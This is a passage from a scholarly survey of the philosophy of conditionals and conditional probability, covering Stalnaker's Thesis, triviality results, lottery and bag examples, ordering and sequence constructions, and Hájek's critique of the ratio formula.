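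Their own account keeps the conditional probability as the measure of acceptability, provided that the antecedent is relevant to the consequent in subject matter. They do not define relevance by a rise in probability or by an inference from A to B, because the connections that conditionals express are too varied. Relevance also requires more than the shared topic that makes a conjunction sound natural. "Raccoons have no wings and they cannot breathe under water" sounds fine, but "if raccoons have no wings, they cannot breathe under water" is odd. Krzyżanowska, Collins and Hahn (2017) found that people reject such conditionals even when they accept the corresponding conjunctions. If people are right to reject them, "A and B" does not entail "if A, B", contrary to what Stalnaker and most other theorists hold.

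Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer (2016) found almost the same pattern for probability as for acceptability. They sorted conditionals by the difference P(B|A) − P(B|not A). When the difference was positive, people's probabilities for the conditionals corresponded to the conditional probabilities, but when it was zero or negative, people rated the conditionals as much less probable. Sikorski argues that earlier experiments supported Stalnaker's Thesis because their conditionals had antecedents that obviously favoured the consequents. One conditional, for example, was that sales of a football boot would rise if Adidas persuaded more stars to wear it. He suggests that the evidence supports at most a version of the thesis for positively relevant conditionals.

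The numbers in the card experiments do not fit this explanation. In the pack that Evans and colleagues described, a circle has a probability of 1/5 if the card is yellow and 1/2 if it is red, so the antecedent makes the consequent less likely. The same is true of Vittorio's conditional, because Paolo certainly has the 3 if he does not have the 8, but has it with a probability of only 1/2 if he does. Many people gave the conditional probability anyway. Being a spade is irrelevant to being an ace, but 1/13 still seems the only sensible answer when someone asks how probable it is that a card is an ace if it is a spade. López-Astorga and colleagues also report that relevance had no reliable effect when Oberauer, Weidenfeld and Fischer varied it through the frequencies in a pack.

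Relevance therefore seems to matter much more when people read a conditional as a remark that somebody has a reason to make than when they treat it as a question about chances. One would expect this if relevance belonged to the pragmatics of conversation, but the direct evidence is mixed. One experiment found that relevance affects judgments of truth much less than judgments of probability, as the pragmatic explanation predicts, while others found clear effects on truth. In 2019 Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues tested whether the suggestion of relevance behaves like three familiar kinds of pragmatic content. They checked whether speakers can cancel it, whether it survives embedding as presuppositions do, and whether people treat it as a side remark. All three tests were negative. Sikorski concludes that the pragmatic explanation lacks support, but Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues still think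 one version of it is likely, in which relevance is a conventional implicature like the contrast that "but" conveys.

### Two bags of balls

Stefan Kaufmann (2004) described a case where the conditional probability seems wrong even though the antecedent is plainly relevant. In it, someone is about to draw a ball from one of two bags.

| | Bag X | Bag Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that this is the bag | 1/4 | 3/4 |
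| Red balls with a black spot | 9 | 1 |
| Red balls without a spot | 1 | 9 |
| White balls | 2 | 50 |

Drawing a red ball is much more likely from bag X, where most of the balls are red, than from bag Y, so learning that the ball is red raises the probability of bag X from 1/4 to 5/8. The conditional probability of a black spot given a red ball is therefore 9/10 × 5/8 + 1/10 × 3/8 = 0.6. But when Kaufmann asked ten people whether the probability that the ball will have a black spot if it is red was high, fifty-fifty or low, nine said "low".

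He explained this by a "local" interpretation of the conditional. People work out the conditional probability separately for each bag and then average the results, weighted by the bags' original probabilities: 9/10 × 1/4 + 1/10 × 3/4 = 0.3. They ignore the fact that drawing a red ball would be evidence about which bag it came from.

*Adams Thesis and the Local Interpretation of Conditionals* disputes that people reason in this way systematically, and reports an informal survey in which opinion on the original case was about evenly divided. In an extension of the case, you keep drawing from the same bag without putting balls back, and compare "if I pick a red ball first, the first red ball I pick will have a spot" with "if I pick a white ball first, the first red ball I pick will have a spot". The local value is 0.3 for both, whereas the conditional probabilities are 0.6 and 0.15. Of 16 calculus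 students, only five were equally confident of both sentences, six were more confident of the first, two were more confident of the second, and three answered that no value exists.

These samples are tiny, but another of the paper's examples hardly needs a survey. Rose knows which bag it is and reports it correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. On the local interpretation, "if Rose says that it is bag X, it is bag Y" should get a confidence of 3/4, the original probability of bag Y, but nobody would say this. People take the antecedent as evidence when the connection is obvious, which suggests that those who answer "low" about the spotted ball have overlooked a less obvious connection.

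Michael Zhao has suggested, more charitably, that the local reading arises when people imagine bringing the antecedent about. If the person drawing decided to take a red ball from whichever bag was there, the colour would reveal nothing about the bag, and the conditional probability of a spot would be 0.3. The critics reply that these people are imagining a situation with different probabilities from the one described. If so, 0.3 is the correct conditional probability in the imagined situation, and it is not a counterexample to the thesis.

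### Mistakes and meanings

Kaufmann asked whether the local interpretation might be a widespread fallacy, and tried to show that it is sometimes the better guide to action. He considered a bet that is called off if the antecedent is false, and weighted the possible results by the probability of each bag. But the bet stands only if the ball is red, so the right weights are the probabilities of drawing a red ball from each bag, 5/24 for X and 3/24 for Y. At a price of 0.6 for a prize of 1, the buyer expects to gain 0.3 if a red ball comes from X and to lose 0.5 if it comes from Y. The weighted gain and loss cancel, so the fair price is the conditional probability.

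Ciardelli and Ommundsen explain apparent counterexamples in general in a similar way. They argue that some contexts encourage people to calculate with laws that hold for factual sentences but fail for conditionals. The local calculation fits this description because it applies the law of total probability to a conditional, with the two bags as the cases.

Such diagnoses call for caution, because they can protect any thesis from any data. Stalnaker's Thesis combines a claim about what "if" means with a claim about how confident a rational person should be. Speakers have authority over the meaning of their words but not over probability. In well-known experiments, many people rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, and nobody takes this to refute the probability calculus. It is reasonable to treat a judgment as a mistake if people would withdraw it once they saw what it implies.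 People who answer with the probability of the conjunction would have to say that "if Paolo has the 8, he has the 8" has a probability of only 2/3, and few would stand by that. By contrast, people seem to stand by the answer 1/2 after reflection.

Timothy Williamson defends the material conditional by arguing that people assess conditionals with a fallible rule of thumb, the Suppositional Procedure. Berto, in *Williamson on Indicatives and Suppositional Heuristics*, doubts that people rely on it in the way Williamson claims. But if Williamson is right, even unanimous answers of 1/2 that survived reflection would be evidence about the rule of thumb, not about the truth conditions of "if". Such answers could not affect the counting argument, because it does not depend on what anyone says about the lottery.

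## Enlarging the space of possibilities

Some of the arguments about learning split the case where ticket 3 won into two halves, so that "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" could be true in one and false in the other. A coin toss determined the half, although the coin had nothing to do with the conditional. A less arbitrary way to split the worlds keeps this conditional a proposition with the right probability, and does the same for every other simple conditional about the tickets.

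### Six orderings

Suppose someone draws all three tickets, one after another, and the first ticket drawn wins. Six possible orderings, each with probability 1/6, now replace the three worlds. "Ticket 1 won" is true in the two orderings that begin with ticket 1, so its probability is still 1/3. Every other proposition about the winner also keeps its probability.

A ticket is an A-ticket if A is true when that ticket wins. A → B is true in an ordering of the tickets if the first A-ticket is also a B-ticket. The winner comes first in the ordering, and if it is not an A-ticket, we go down the ordering to the first ticket that is. For example, "If ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" is true whenever ticket 1 comes before ticket 2.

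| Ordering | "If 1 or 2 won, 1 won" | Probability for Anna | Probability for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | true | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | true | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | false | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | false | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 3, 1, 2 | true | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3, 2, 1 | false | 1/6 | 1/12 |

For Anna, who thinks the lottery was fair, the conditional has a probability of 3/6, which equals the conditional probability. Ben thinks ticket 1 had twice the chance of either of the others. For him, the probabilities of the three rows where the conditional is true add up to 2/3, which again equals the conditional probability.

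The rule behind Ben's column comes from Justin Khoo, and Goldstein and Santorio (2021), in *Probability for Epistemic Modalities*, build their theory on it. One draws the tickets without replacement and multiplies the chances at each step. The chance of 3, 1, 2 is the chance that ticket 3 comes first, times the chance of ticket 1 once ticket 3 is gone:

P(3) × P(1) / (P(1) + P(2)) = 1/4 × (1/2)/(3/4) = 1/6.

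Under this rule, the thesis holds for every simple conditional. To see why, we can group the orderings by which tickets come out before the first A-ticket. In every group, all the A-tickets are still in the drum just before the first one is drawn, and their chances relative to one another are the same as at the start. So the chance that the first A-ticket is a B-ticket is P(A and B)/P(A) in each group, and therefore overall.

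Anna and Ben can also mean the same thing by the conditional, because a single set of orderings has a probability of 1/2 for her and 2/3 for him. No set of the original three worlds could have both probabilities. However, this approach restricts what they may believe about the fallbacks. Once Anna has settled how probable each winner is, the rule fixes her probabilities for all six orderings, so she cannot think that 3, 1, 2 is more likely than 3, 2, 1.

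### Lewis's proof and Hájek's count

If ticket 1 lost, four orderings remain, and the conditional is true in one of them, namely 3, 1, 2. Its probability given that ticket 1 lost is therefore 1/4, whereas Lewis's proof needs it to be 0. The law of total probability holds as usual:

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2.

Lewis derived the 0 by assuming that Anna's beliefs would still satisfy the thesis after she conditionalized on the news, and in the model they don't. The orderings are therefore consistent with Lewis's theorem, but they show that a person's beliefs can satisfy the thesis at one time, for all simple conditionals, without being trivial.

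Hájek's counting argument is harder to avoid. The model's six orderings are equally likely, so every proposition in it has a probability that is a multiple of 1/6. Let C be the sentence "ticket 1 or 2 won, or else, if one of them did, ticket 1 did". C is false only in the ordering 3, 2, 1, and ticket 1 won in two of the remaining five orderings. The probability that ticket 1 won, given C, is therefore 2/5, and no proposition in the model has that probability. The six orderings provide enough propositions for conditionals about the tickets, but not for conditionals whose antecedents contain those conditionals.

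One can enlarge the space a second time, but the new conditionals create further antecedents. In *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, Bacon (2015) uses this regress to explain why the full thesis needs infinitely many possibilities. Each set of possibilities is a potential antecedent, and each antecedent raises a further question about what is true if it holds. Bacon credits Ned Hall (1994) with the proof that even countably many worlds are too few.

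A finite space is enough if we limit how deeply conditionals can be nested. Węgrecki and Wroński describe a finite enlargement that can be repeated for each further level of nesting. For three worlds, it yields six possibilities with exactly the probabilities of the six orderings. For more worlds, it yields more possibilities than there are orderings. Four worlds become 96 possibilities, compared with 24 orderings, and applying the enlargement a second time to the lottery would turn six possibilities into nearly two trillion. Whenever the believer learns something, the construction has to start again from the new probabilities.

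### Infinite sequences

Van Fraassen had already given a construction without a last level in 1976. In his version one puts each ticket back before the next draw and goes on drawing for ever, so that a possibility is an infinite sequence of tickets. "If ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" is true if ticket 1 comes up before ticket 2 does. That may happen on the first draw, or on the second after ticket 3 came first, and so on, which gives

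1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2.

The two constructions agree on simple conditionals but differ on "if ticket 1 or 2 won, then if ticket 1 did not win, ticket 2 did". To evaluate a conditional whose consequent is another conditional, van Fraassen drops everything before the first draw that makes the antecedent true and evaluates the consequent in the rest of the sequence. Under this rule, the sentence is false in only one of the six orderings (1, 3, 2), so its probability is 5/6. The conditional probability of its consequent on its antecedent is 3/4, so the thesis fails. In the infinite sequences, the sentence has probability 3/4, as the thesis requires, because drawn tickets are put back and the rest of a sequence therefore has the same chances as the whole.

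Dorr and Mandelkern (2024) state in *Sequence and Consequence* that any probabilities for sentences without "if" can be extended to infinite sequences, provided they are countably additive, meaning that the addition rule also holds for infinite lists of incompatible propositions. The extension can always be chosen so that the thesis holds for conditionals with a simple conditional in either the antecedent or the consequent, as long as the other part contains no "if". The conditional obeys all of C2, the logic that Stalnaker had hoped to derive from the thesis.

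Van Fraassen also proved an unrestricted result, for a weaker logic that he called CE. As van Fraassen now presents it, the logic adds four laws to the ordinary laws for "and", "or" and "not":

- "If A, B" and "if A, C" are together equivalent to "if A, B and C".
- "If A, B, or if A, C" is equivalent to "if A, B or C".
- "A, and if A, B" is equivalent to "A and B".
- "If A, A" is always true.

Any countable collection of propositions with probabilities can be extended to a larger space that preserves those probabilities and contains a conditional that obeys the four laws and satisfies the thesis at any depth of nesting. Pruss (2019), in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality*, does not require the collection to be countable. He uses Dorothy Maharam's theorems about the structure of probability spaces to prove that any probability space has an extension with a conditional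 that satisfies the thesis and a number of axioms.

These theorems are consistent with Hájek's. The probability function on three worlds still has no conditional that satisfies the thesis, and the conditional that does satisfy it belongs to another function, defined on a larger space. Węgrecki and Wroński therefore describe their result as support for a weakened form of universal tailoring. How much this helps a defender of the thesis depends on whether the larger space fairly describes what someone thinking about three tickets has in mind.

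### Stalnaker's objection

The unrestricted thesis is consistent with CE, but Stalnaker showed in a 1974 letter to van Fraassen that it is not consistent with C2. (Dorr and Mandelkern explain that the letter predates the 1976 publication of the paper it answers.) No non-trivial model of C2 satisfies the thesis for all antecedents of the form "A, or if B, C", even when A, B and C are free of conditionals.

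The sentence C from the counting argument has this form, and the lottery shows where the problem arises. The thesis requires "if C, ticket 1 won" to have a probability of 2/5. Where C is true, this conditional is true if and only if ticket 1 won, which contributes 1/3. The remaining 1/15 would have to come from the cases where C is false, in which ticket 3 won and "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" is false.

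By a law of C2 that Dorr and Mandelkern call Reciprocity, when "if A, B" and "if B, A" are both true, whatever is true if A is also true if B. Suppose that "if C, ticket 1 won" were true in one of the cases where C is false. Then "if C, ticket 1 or 2 won" would also be true there. So would "if ticket 1 or 2 won, C", because "ticket 1 or 2 won" entails C. By Reciprocity, "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" would then be true, but it is false in all the cases where C is false. So "if C, ticket 1 won" is false in all of them too, and its probability is 1/3 however finely one divides the worlds. Without Reciprocity, the conditional can be true in two fifths of the cases where C is false, which makes its probability 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/6 = 2/5.

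A defender must therefore give up either Reciprocity or the thesis for some antecedents that contain conditionals. Dorr and Mandelkern, whose paper was under revision until May 2026, worked out how much of the thesis is compatible with C2. In van Fraassen's infinite sequences, the thesis holds for any consequent if the antecedent is a conjunction of simple conditionals, and this result no longer requires countable additivity. But it cannot hold for all antecedents of the form "if A, then if B, C". The sequences also validate some laws that go beyond C2. To find out whether the thesis supports those laws, Dorr and Mandelkern replaced the sequences with infinitely branching trees, in which every fallback has its own fallbacks. The trees validate C2 and nothing stronger, and they still satisfy the thesis for antecedents without "if".

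| Construction | Where the thesis holds | Laws of the conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Węgrecki and Wroński, finite spaces | Original propositions, nested up to a chosen depth | The laws of CE |
| Dorr and Mandelkern, sequences | Antecedents that are conjunctions of simple conditionals, any consequent | C2 and some further laws |
| Dorr and Mandelkern, trees | Antecedents without "if", any consequent | C2 |
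| Bacon | Everywhere | C2 without Reciprocity |
| Van Fraassen, unrestricted result | Everywhere | CE |

Bacon gives up Reciprocity. He thinks of a conditional as picking one of the A-worlds at random, with more probable worlds more likely to be picked. The world picked for one antecedent can differ from the world picked for another, even if both antecedents are true at each of these worlds. He can still explain why Reciprocity looks valid, since anyone who is certain of its premises in a given context must also be certain of its conclusion.

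Bacon also argues against restricting the thesis to simple antecedents. In his example, three of ten vases are shatter-proof and seven would break if dropped, and two of those seven are priceless. The conditional "vase number eight is priceless if it is one of those that broke if dropped" seems to have probability 2/7, although its antecedent contains another conditional. The antecedent could have used the word "fragile" instead, and it is hard to believe that a rule about probability should depend on whether the word "if" appears.

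An example that Dorr and Mandelkern adapt from Stefan Kaufmann points the other way. John is very likely to go to a party, but he dislikes Liam and is very unlikely to go if Liam is going. How probable is it that John will go, if Liam will go if John does? Presumably not very. But let A be "John will go" and B "Liam will go". If the thesis holds for the antecedent A → B, the answer must be

P(A and B) / P(A → B) = P(A and B) / P(B|A) = P(A),

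which is high. This counts against every construction that satisfies the thesis for such antecedents, including Bacon's. People seem to treat the embedded conditionals in both examples as reports of some standing fact, the fragility of a vase or Liam's habit of following John around. Such a fact can be evidence about whether the antecedent is true, and the thesis makes the conditional independent of its antecedent. The vases don't reveal the difference because fragility was no guide to which of them fell.

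### What separates the extra possibilities?

Most lotteries draw only one ticket. If ticket 3 won such a lottery, it is unclear what would make 3, 1, 2 the true ordering rather than 3, 2, 1.

Stalnaker's original account suggests that the fallback is the world most similar to the actual one. Bacon borrows an example from Dorothy Edgington to show that similarity gives the wrong probabilities. A car with an unknown amount of petrol stopped after somewhere between 0 and 100 miles, with all distances equally likely. Consider "if it went at least 50 miles, it went exactly 50". If the car stopped short of 50 miles, the most similar world in which it went at least 50 is one where it went exactly 50, so the conditional would be true in about half of all cases. But its probability should be about 1/50, with distances rounded to the nearest mile.

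Bacon takes the selected world to be the one that describes how things are if A, and he doesn't try to reduce this to anything else. On his view, if a fair coin stays in someone's pocket, then either it landed heads if it was flipped or it landed tails if it was flipped, but no evidence could settle which. He compares this to vagueness. Someone who knows exactly how many hairs a man has may still have to be uncertain whether the man is bald. Similarly, someone who knows that the fair coin was never flipped has to give probability 1/2 to "it landed heads if it was flipped".

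Bacon holds that when we seem to learn such things, for instance that the light will go off if the fuse blows, we know something stronger, that the light goes off whenever the fuse blows, and the conditional follows from it. This is plausible, but it gives the extra possibilities only a small role, since nobody can investigate them on their own and a rational person's probabilities for them follow from her probabilities for ordinary facts. Khoo's *The Meaning of If* (2022), for example, accepts this and treats the questions that conditionals answer as in some sense not factual. Dorr and Mandelkern set the issue aside, since the logic is the same either way.

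### Whose evidence?

After Anna hears that ticket 1 lost, the proposition she expressed earlier with "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" has a probability of 1/4. Contextualists say that she no longer uses the sentence for that proposition. In the ordering model, Boylan and Mandelkern make the conditional depend on the evidence. It is true if the first A-ticket that the evidence leaves open is a B-ticket. Once Anna's evidence excludes ticket 1, the first remaining ticket among 1 and 2 is ticket 2 in every ordering, so the conditional is false in every ordering, as it should be.

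Bacon's version of the thesis says that your probability for "if A, B" equals your conditional probability when the evidence that fixes the meaning of the sentence is also the evidence you have. The thesis does not apply when the two differ, as in his example of a fair coin that may have been flipped. Alice and Bob both know that Alice will hear about it if, and only if, the coin was flipped and landed tails. If Alice hears nothing, she can truly say "if the coin was flipped, it landed heads". If she does hear, the sentence is false when she says it. So Bob should think that the sentence, as Alice would use it, is true unless the coin was flipped and landed tails. If the chance of a flip was 10 per cent, the probability that it is true is 95 per cent. Bob's own conditional probability of heads given a flip is 1/2, which is also the probability he would give the conditional if asked about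 it directly.

In this account, a conditional's meaning depends on what the evidence rules out, not on how probable the remaining possibilities are. Bacon thinks this makes the account more modest than repeating van Fraassen's construction for each new state of belief, which would let a slight shift in confidence change what a sentence means. The account also fits how linguists treat words like "might" and "must".

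Bacon credits Korzukhin with a general result about the natural rule that whether "if A, B" is true in a world depends only on which A-cases the evidence leaves open. This rule cannot be combined with the assumption that any proposition can be somebody's total evidence. Suppose, for example, that Anna's total evidence is C. The open A-cases are the same as before, so under the rule the sentence still expresses the same proposition. But learning C raises the probability of that proposition without changing the conditional probability, as the arguments about learning showed. Bacon therefore provides two models. One keeps the rule and allows only propositions without conditional content to be total evidence, which suits his view that nobody learns bare conditional facts. The other allows any evidence and requires only that the selected world be compatible with it.

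Goldstein and Santorio think contextualism posits far too much variation in meaning, and variation that speakers never notice. Suppose Alice and Bob have different evidence and disagree about how likely it is that if it's raining in Melbourne, it's raining in Sydney too. They don't seem to be talking past each other, as they would be if each said "it is raining" about a different city. In that case, they could easily discover the misunderstanding.

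### Removing tickets instead of orderings

Goldstein and Santorio keep the meaning of the conditional constant and change the rule for learning. When Anna learns that ticket 1 lost, she should cross ticket 1 out of all six orderings rather than discard the orderings that begin with it. Three of them then become 2, 3 and the other three become 3, 2, so each shortened ordering has probability 1/2. Ticket 1 is no longer available even as a fallback, so "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" has probability 0.

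They call this rule hyperconditionalization. It gives the same result as conditionalizing on the three tickets alone and then rebuilding the orderings, much as Alice did in Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz's example. It therefore agrees with ordinary conditionalization for sentences without conditionals or words like "might". The thesis for simple conditionals still holds after any such update. Like Alice's method, the rule is bold but not moderate.

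To show that the fault lies with conditionalization, Goldstein and Santorio derive a similar absurdity without using "if". Someone who learns that a coin landed heads should be certain that it might have landed heads, and someone who learns that it landed tails should give "it might have landed heads" a probability of 0. If both learn by conditionalizing, the law of total probability implies that, before the result is known, "it might have landed heads" is only as probable as "it landed heads", which has a probability of 1/2. But at that point it is certain that the coin might have landed heads. This parallel gives some reason to look for a single solution to both problems. It doesn't favour a new rule for learning over a change in meaning, though, because "might" is one of the words that contextualists most readily tie to the speaker's evidence. The two approaches also assign the same probabilities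 to all simple conditionals, before and after an announcement, so we cannot use judgments about those probabilities to choose between them.

Hyperconditionalization is a form of imaging, which Hájek listed among the alternatives to conditionalization. In Stalnaker's semantics, the probability of "if A, B" is the probability of B after imaging on A. With only three worlds, imaging on "ticket 1 or 2 won" must move all of ticket 3's probability to one ticket, so the conditional gets 2/3 or 1/3. With orderings, half of that probability goes to ticket 1 and half to ticket 2. Flaminio (2025), in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*, studies this correspondence in general and asks which rules for updating probabilities can be represented by choosing a suitable conditional.

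### Conditionals that ought to be certain

Most people would call the earlier sentence "if ticket 1 or 2 won, then if ticket 1 did not win, ticket 2 did" certain. But the consequent alone has a probability of 1/2, and it can only be true if ticket 1 or 2 won, which has a probability of 2/3. The conditional probability is therefore 1/2 divided by 2/3, or 3/4, which is the value van Fraassen's sequences assign to the whole sentence. The constructions that extend the thesis to nested consequents therefore satisfy it here but seem to get the English sentence wrong.

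Goldstein and Santorio use an example of this kind, about a die, as a counterexample to the unrestricted thesis. On their account, one evaluates the consequent after crossing out every ticket the antecedent excludes. Only tickets 1 and 2 are left, so if ticket 1 did not win, ticket 2 did, and the sentence has probability 1. The probability of "if A, B" always equals the probability of B after one updates on A by hyperconditionalization. This agrees with the ratio formula as long as A and B contain no conditionals.

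Boylan and Mandelkern argue that nesting is only part of the problem. Their example is from the American presidential election of 1980. Suppose the chances of winning were 70 per cent for Reagan, 25 for Carter and 5 for Anderson. "Either Carter will win or else, if it's not Reagan, it will be Anderson" sounds very probable. But the probability that Anderson wins, given that Reagan loses, is only 1/6, and a disjunction cannot be more probable than the sum of its disjuncts' probabilities, so the sentence should have a probability of at most about 42 per cent. Similarly, in the lottery, "either ticket 3 won or else, if ticket 1 did not, ticket 2 did" sounds certain, but it is false in the ordering 1, 3, 2 and has a probability of 5/6.

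They attribute this to the context in which a listener hears the second half of the sentence. After "either ticket 3 won or else", the listener assumes that ticket 3 lost, and given that, ticket 2 must have won if ticket 1 did not. The conditional is simple, and on its own it has a probability of 1/2. So even a thesis restricted to simple conditionals can hold only for those that stand alone.

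## Where the ratio formula gives no answer

All of these constructions are attempts to find a proposition whose probability equals P(B|A), and they equate P(B|A) with the ratio P(A and B)/P(A). In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), Hájek argues that this formula is an analysis of conditional probability, which can be right or wrong, and that it fails because many conditional probabilities have clear values where the ratio has none.

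### A definition or an analysis?

Most authors call the ratio formula a definition. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) still introduces it that way, and Jackson insisted on it when he defended Adams' Thesis. Nobody could object if "P(B|A)" were only a new symbol, but readers already know what it is for one thing to be probable given another. Jackson relied on this when he remarked that the unions will very probably be pleased given that unemployment drops sharply, because he expected readers to agree without dividing one number by another.

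Hájek draws an analogy with the material conditional. Logicians can define a connective by a truth table, but this doesn't settle whether the English word "if" has that truth table. Similarly, one can define a symbol by a ratio and still ask whether that ratio is the probability of B given A. The lottery example supports the formula, which correctly gives 1/2, but Hájek's counterexamples come from other cases.

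### Possibilities with probability zero

Suppose an infinitely fine dart lands somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, and regions of equal length are equally likely to be hit. Each single point has probability 0. Hájek says the probability that the dart landed on 1/4, given that it landed on 1/4 or 3/4, is 1/2, but the ratio formula gives 0 divided by 0.

A die example raises the same problem without relying on intuitions about infinitely fine darts. Suppose you learn that the die landed odd and conditionalize, so "it landed even" now has probability 0. The probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, should surely be 1, but the ratio formula gives no value. Hájek thinks that hardly anything about conditional probability is more basic than that a possible proposition has probability 1 given itself. The problem also arises for objective chances. If a coin landed heads at noon, then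 a minute later the chance that it landed tails is 0, but the chance that it landed tails, given that it landed tails, should still be 1.

One response is regularity, the requirement that rational people never give probability 0 to anything possible. Regularity conflicts with conditionalization, which gives probability 0 to whatever the evidence rules out. It also implies that an omniscient being is irrational for being certain which world is actual.

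A more mathematical way out is to apply the ratio formula to short intervals around the two points and take the limit as the intervals shrink. If the intervals are always equally long, the ratio is always 1/2. But if the one around 1/4 is always twice as long as the other, the ratio is always 2/3, although the intervals shrink to the same two points. Choosing the right intervals seems to require knowing the answer in advance. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) makes the general point that different sequences approaching the same event yield different limits. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) also denies that such limits give conditional probability distributions in general.

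The paradox in the first of these titles shows that even natural sequences can give different answers. A point picked at random on a sphere turns out to lie on the equator. How probable is it that the point lies on the quarter of the equator centred on longitude 0? If we close in on the equator with ever narrower bands of latitude, the answer is 1/4. If we instead use ever thinner wedges, like segments of an orange, with their tips on the equator at 90 degrees east and west, the answer is about 0.35, because the wedges are widest at longitudes 0 and 180.

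Kolmogorov, whose axioms are the standard ones, knew about the problem and proposed a more elaborate theory in which one conditions on the outcome of an experiment, such as a measurement of the point's latitude. The conditional probabilities of X must average out to the correct unconditional probabilities, which means that for every event E the experiment can settle, the integral over E of the probability of X given the outcome must equal P(X and E). The bands and the wedges belong to different experiments, so their different answers don't contradict each other.

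Hájek accepts that this theory gives the intuitive value of 1/2 for the dart. But the paradox weakens some of his examples, since a value that seems obvious may depend on an unstated choice of experiment. He anticipates this objection and replies that his argument only needs there to be some answer, whatever it is. His safest examples are those that ask for the probability of a proposition given itself, which is 1 whichever experiment is chosen.

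### The Four Horn theorem

Hájek also proves that such failures are unavoidable. The theorem is about collections that are uncountable, which means too large to be numbered off as first, second, third and so on. The points on a line are an example. Take any assignment of probabilities to an uncountable algebra of propositions about an uncountable set of possibilities. According to the Four Horn theorem, it does at least one of the following:

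- It gives probability 0 to uncountably many propositions.
- It gives an infinitesimal probability to uncountably many propositions, that is, a positive one smaller than every ordinary positive number.
- It gives no probability at all to uncountably many propositions.
- It gives a vague probability to uncountably many propositions.

If uncountably many propositions are mutually exclusive, such as one for each point where the dart might land, at most two of them can have a probability of 1/2 or more. In general, at most n can have a probability of 1/n or more, because otherwise their total would exceed 1. Every positive real number is at least 1/n for some n, so only countably many of the propositions can have positive real probabilities. Uncountably many remain, and if the assignment is sharp, each of these has probability 0, an infinitesimal probability or no probability at all.

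If the probability assignment is vague, it can be made precise in at least two ways that give some proposition D different probabilities. Let X be any proposition incompatible with D. If the two ways give X different probabilities, then X's probability is also vague. If they give X the same probability, they must give "D or X" different probabilities, so the probability of "D or X" is vague. When only countably many propositions are incompatible with D, the same reasoning works with "not D" in place of D.

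The theorem doesn't apply to the three-ticket lottery as it stands, because eight propositions are too few. Hájek adds the premise that there really are uncountably many mutually exclusive propositions, so any function defined on fewer leaves most of them without a probability. Anna's function does this, but that is harmless unless she has a clear conditional probability given one of the propositions it leaves out. The theorem establishes how common the trouble spots are, but whether they refute the ratio formula depends on examples.

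### Infinitesimal, vague and missing probabilities

Infinitesimals seem to solve the problem of the dart. If each point has an infinitesimal probability ε, then "1/4 or 3/4" has probability 2ε, and the ratio is 1/2. Hájek objects that nobody can say which number ε is. Number systems that contain infinitesimals provably exist, but there are many of them and no way to single one out. Infinitesimal probabilities also require giving up countable additivity, one of the standard axioms. The first objection seems weaker, because ε divided by 2ε is 1/2 whichever infinitesimal ε is. Infinitesimals don't help with the die, though, since a person who has conditionalized gives "it landed even" a probability of exactly 0.

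Vague probabilities occur in everyday life. Few people have an exact degree of belief that the Democrats will win the next election, but a fair coin plainly has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads given that they do. A common way to represent a vague opinion is by the set of all precise probability functions compatible with it. A defender of the formula can then say that the ratio is 1/2 for every function in the set. Hájek answers that this adds to the ratio formula. He also thinks it is circular, because the set contains only functions that fit all of the person's opinions, including those about conditional probabilities.

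The examples Hájek stresses most involve conditions with no probability at all. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2, although we have no idea who Joe is or whether he ever tosses coins. Similarly, Anna can be sure that ticket 1 would have a 1/3 probability of winning next year's lottery, given that the rules are the same, without having any opinion about whether the lottery will take place.

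Hájek argues against giving "there will be one" a probability of 1/2 on the ground that Anna has no reason to favour either side. The same reasoning would give a probability of 1/2 to Joe's tossing the coin while whistling "Waltzing Matilda", and also to his tossing it while singing "The Star-Spangled Banner". A ratio can be known when its terms are unknown, but the terms must exist. We can tell that two children who balance on a seesaw weigh the same without knowing their weights, because each child has a weight. If Anna has no degree of belief in the condition, the ratio has no denominator.

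The defender can again reply that the ratio is the same however the gap is filled. Hájek thinks this misdescribes someone who has deliberately formed no opinion. He also gives an example in which the gap can't be filled. Certain very irregular sets of points on the dart's line have no defined length, and no countably additive assignment that treats the whole line evenly can give them a probability. Still, if a coin is tossed independently of the dart, the probability of heads given that the dart landed in such a set is 1/2.

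Quantum mechanics provides another case. It gives the probability that a particle turns out to be spin-up given that someone measures its spin in a certain direction, but no probability that a physicist will decide to make that measurement. Several philosophers hold that people deciding what to do cannot assign probabilities to their own options, although they need to know how probable various results are given each option. These cases are harder to dismiss than the irregular sets because people actually use the conditional probabilities involved.

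A natural objection is that the argument proves too much. Someone may have a probability for X and none for "X and Y" or "X and not Y", but nobody concludes that P(X) can differ from the sum of the other two. Hájek agrees that it can't, but he takes the sum rule to be a constraint on the three numbers when all of them exist, not an analysis of P(X). He thinks the ratio formula is also a constraint and not an analysis. If P(A and B) and P(A) are sharp and P(A) is above 0, the probability of B given A must equal their ratio. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, describes this kind of view as holding that the formula is "at best coextensive" with conditional probability.

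### Conditional probability as the basic notion

If conditional probabilities can exist without unconditional ones, it makes sense to start with the conditional ones. Every unconditional probability is also a conditional one, because P(X) is the probability of X given a tautology, a sentence that is true in every world. Hájek therefore proposes to reverse the usual order of explanation. Karl Popper had already given axioms for a function that takes two propositions and returns a number, and some formal languages now contain a two-place probability operator of this kind. Koons (2025), in *Popper Functions*, lists six axioms:

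1. P(X|Y) ≠ 1 for some X and Y. Not everything is certain on every condition.
2. P(X|X) = 1. Every proposition is certain given itself.
3. P(X|Y and Z) = P(X|Z and Y). The order of the conditions makes no difference.
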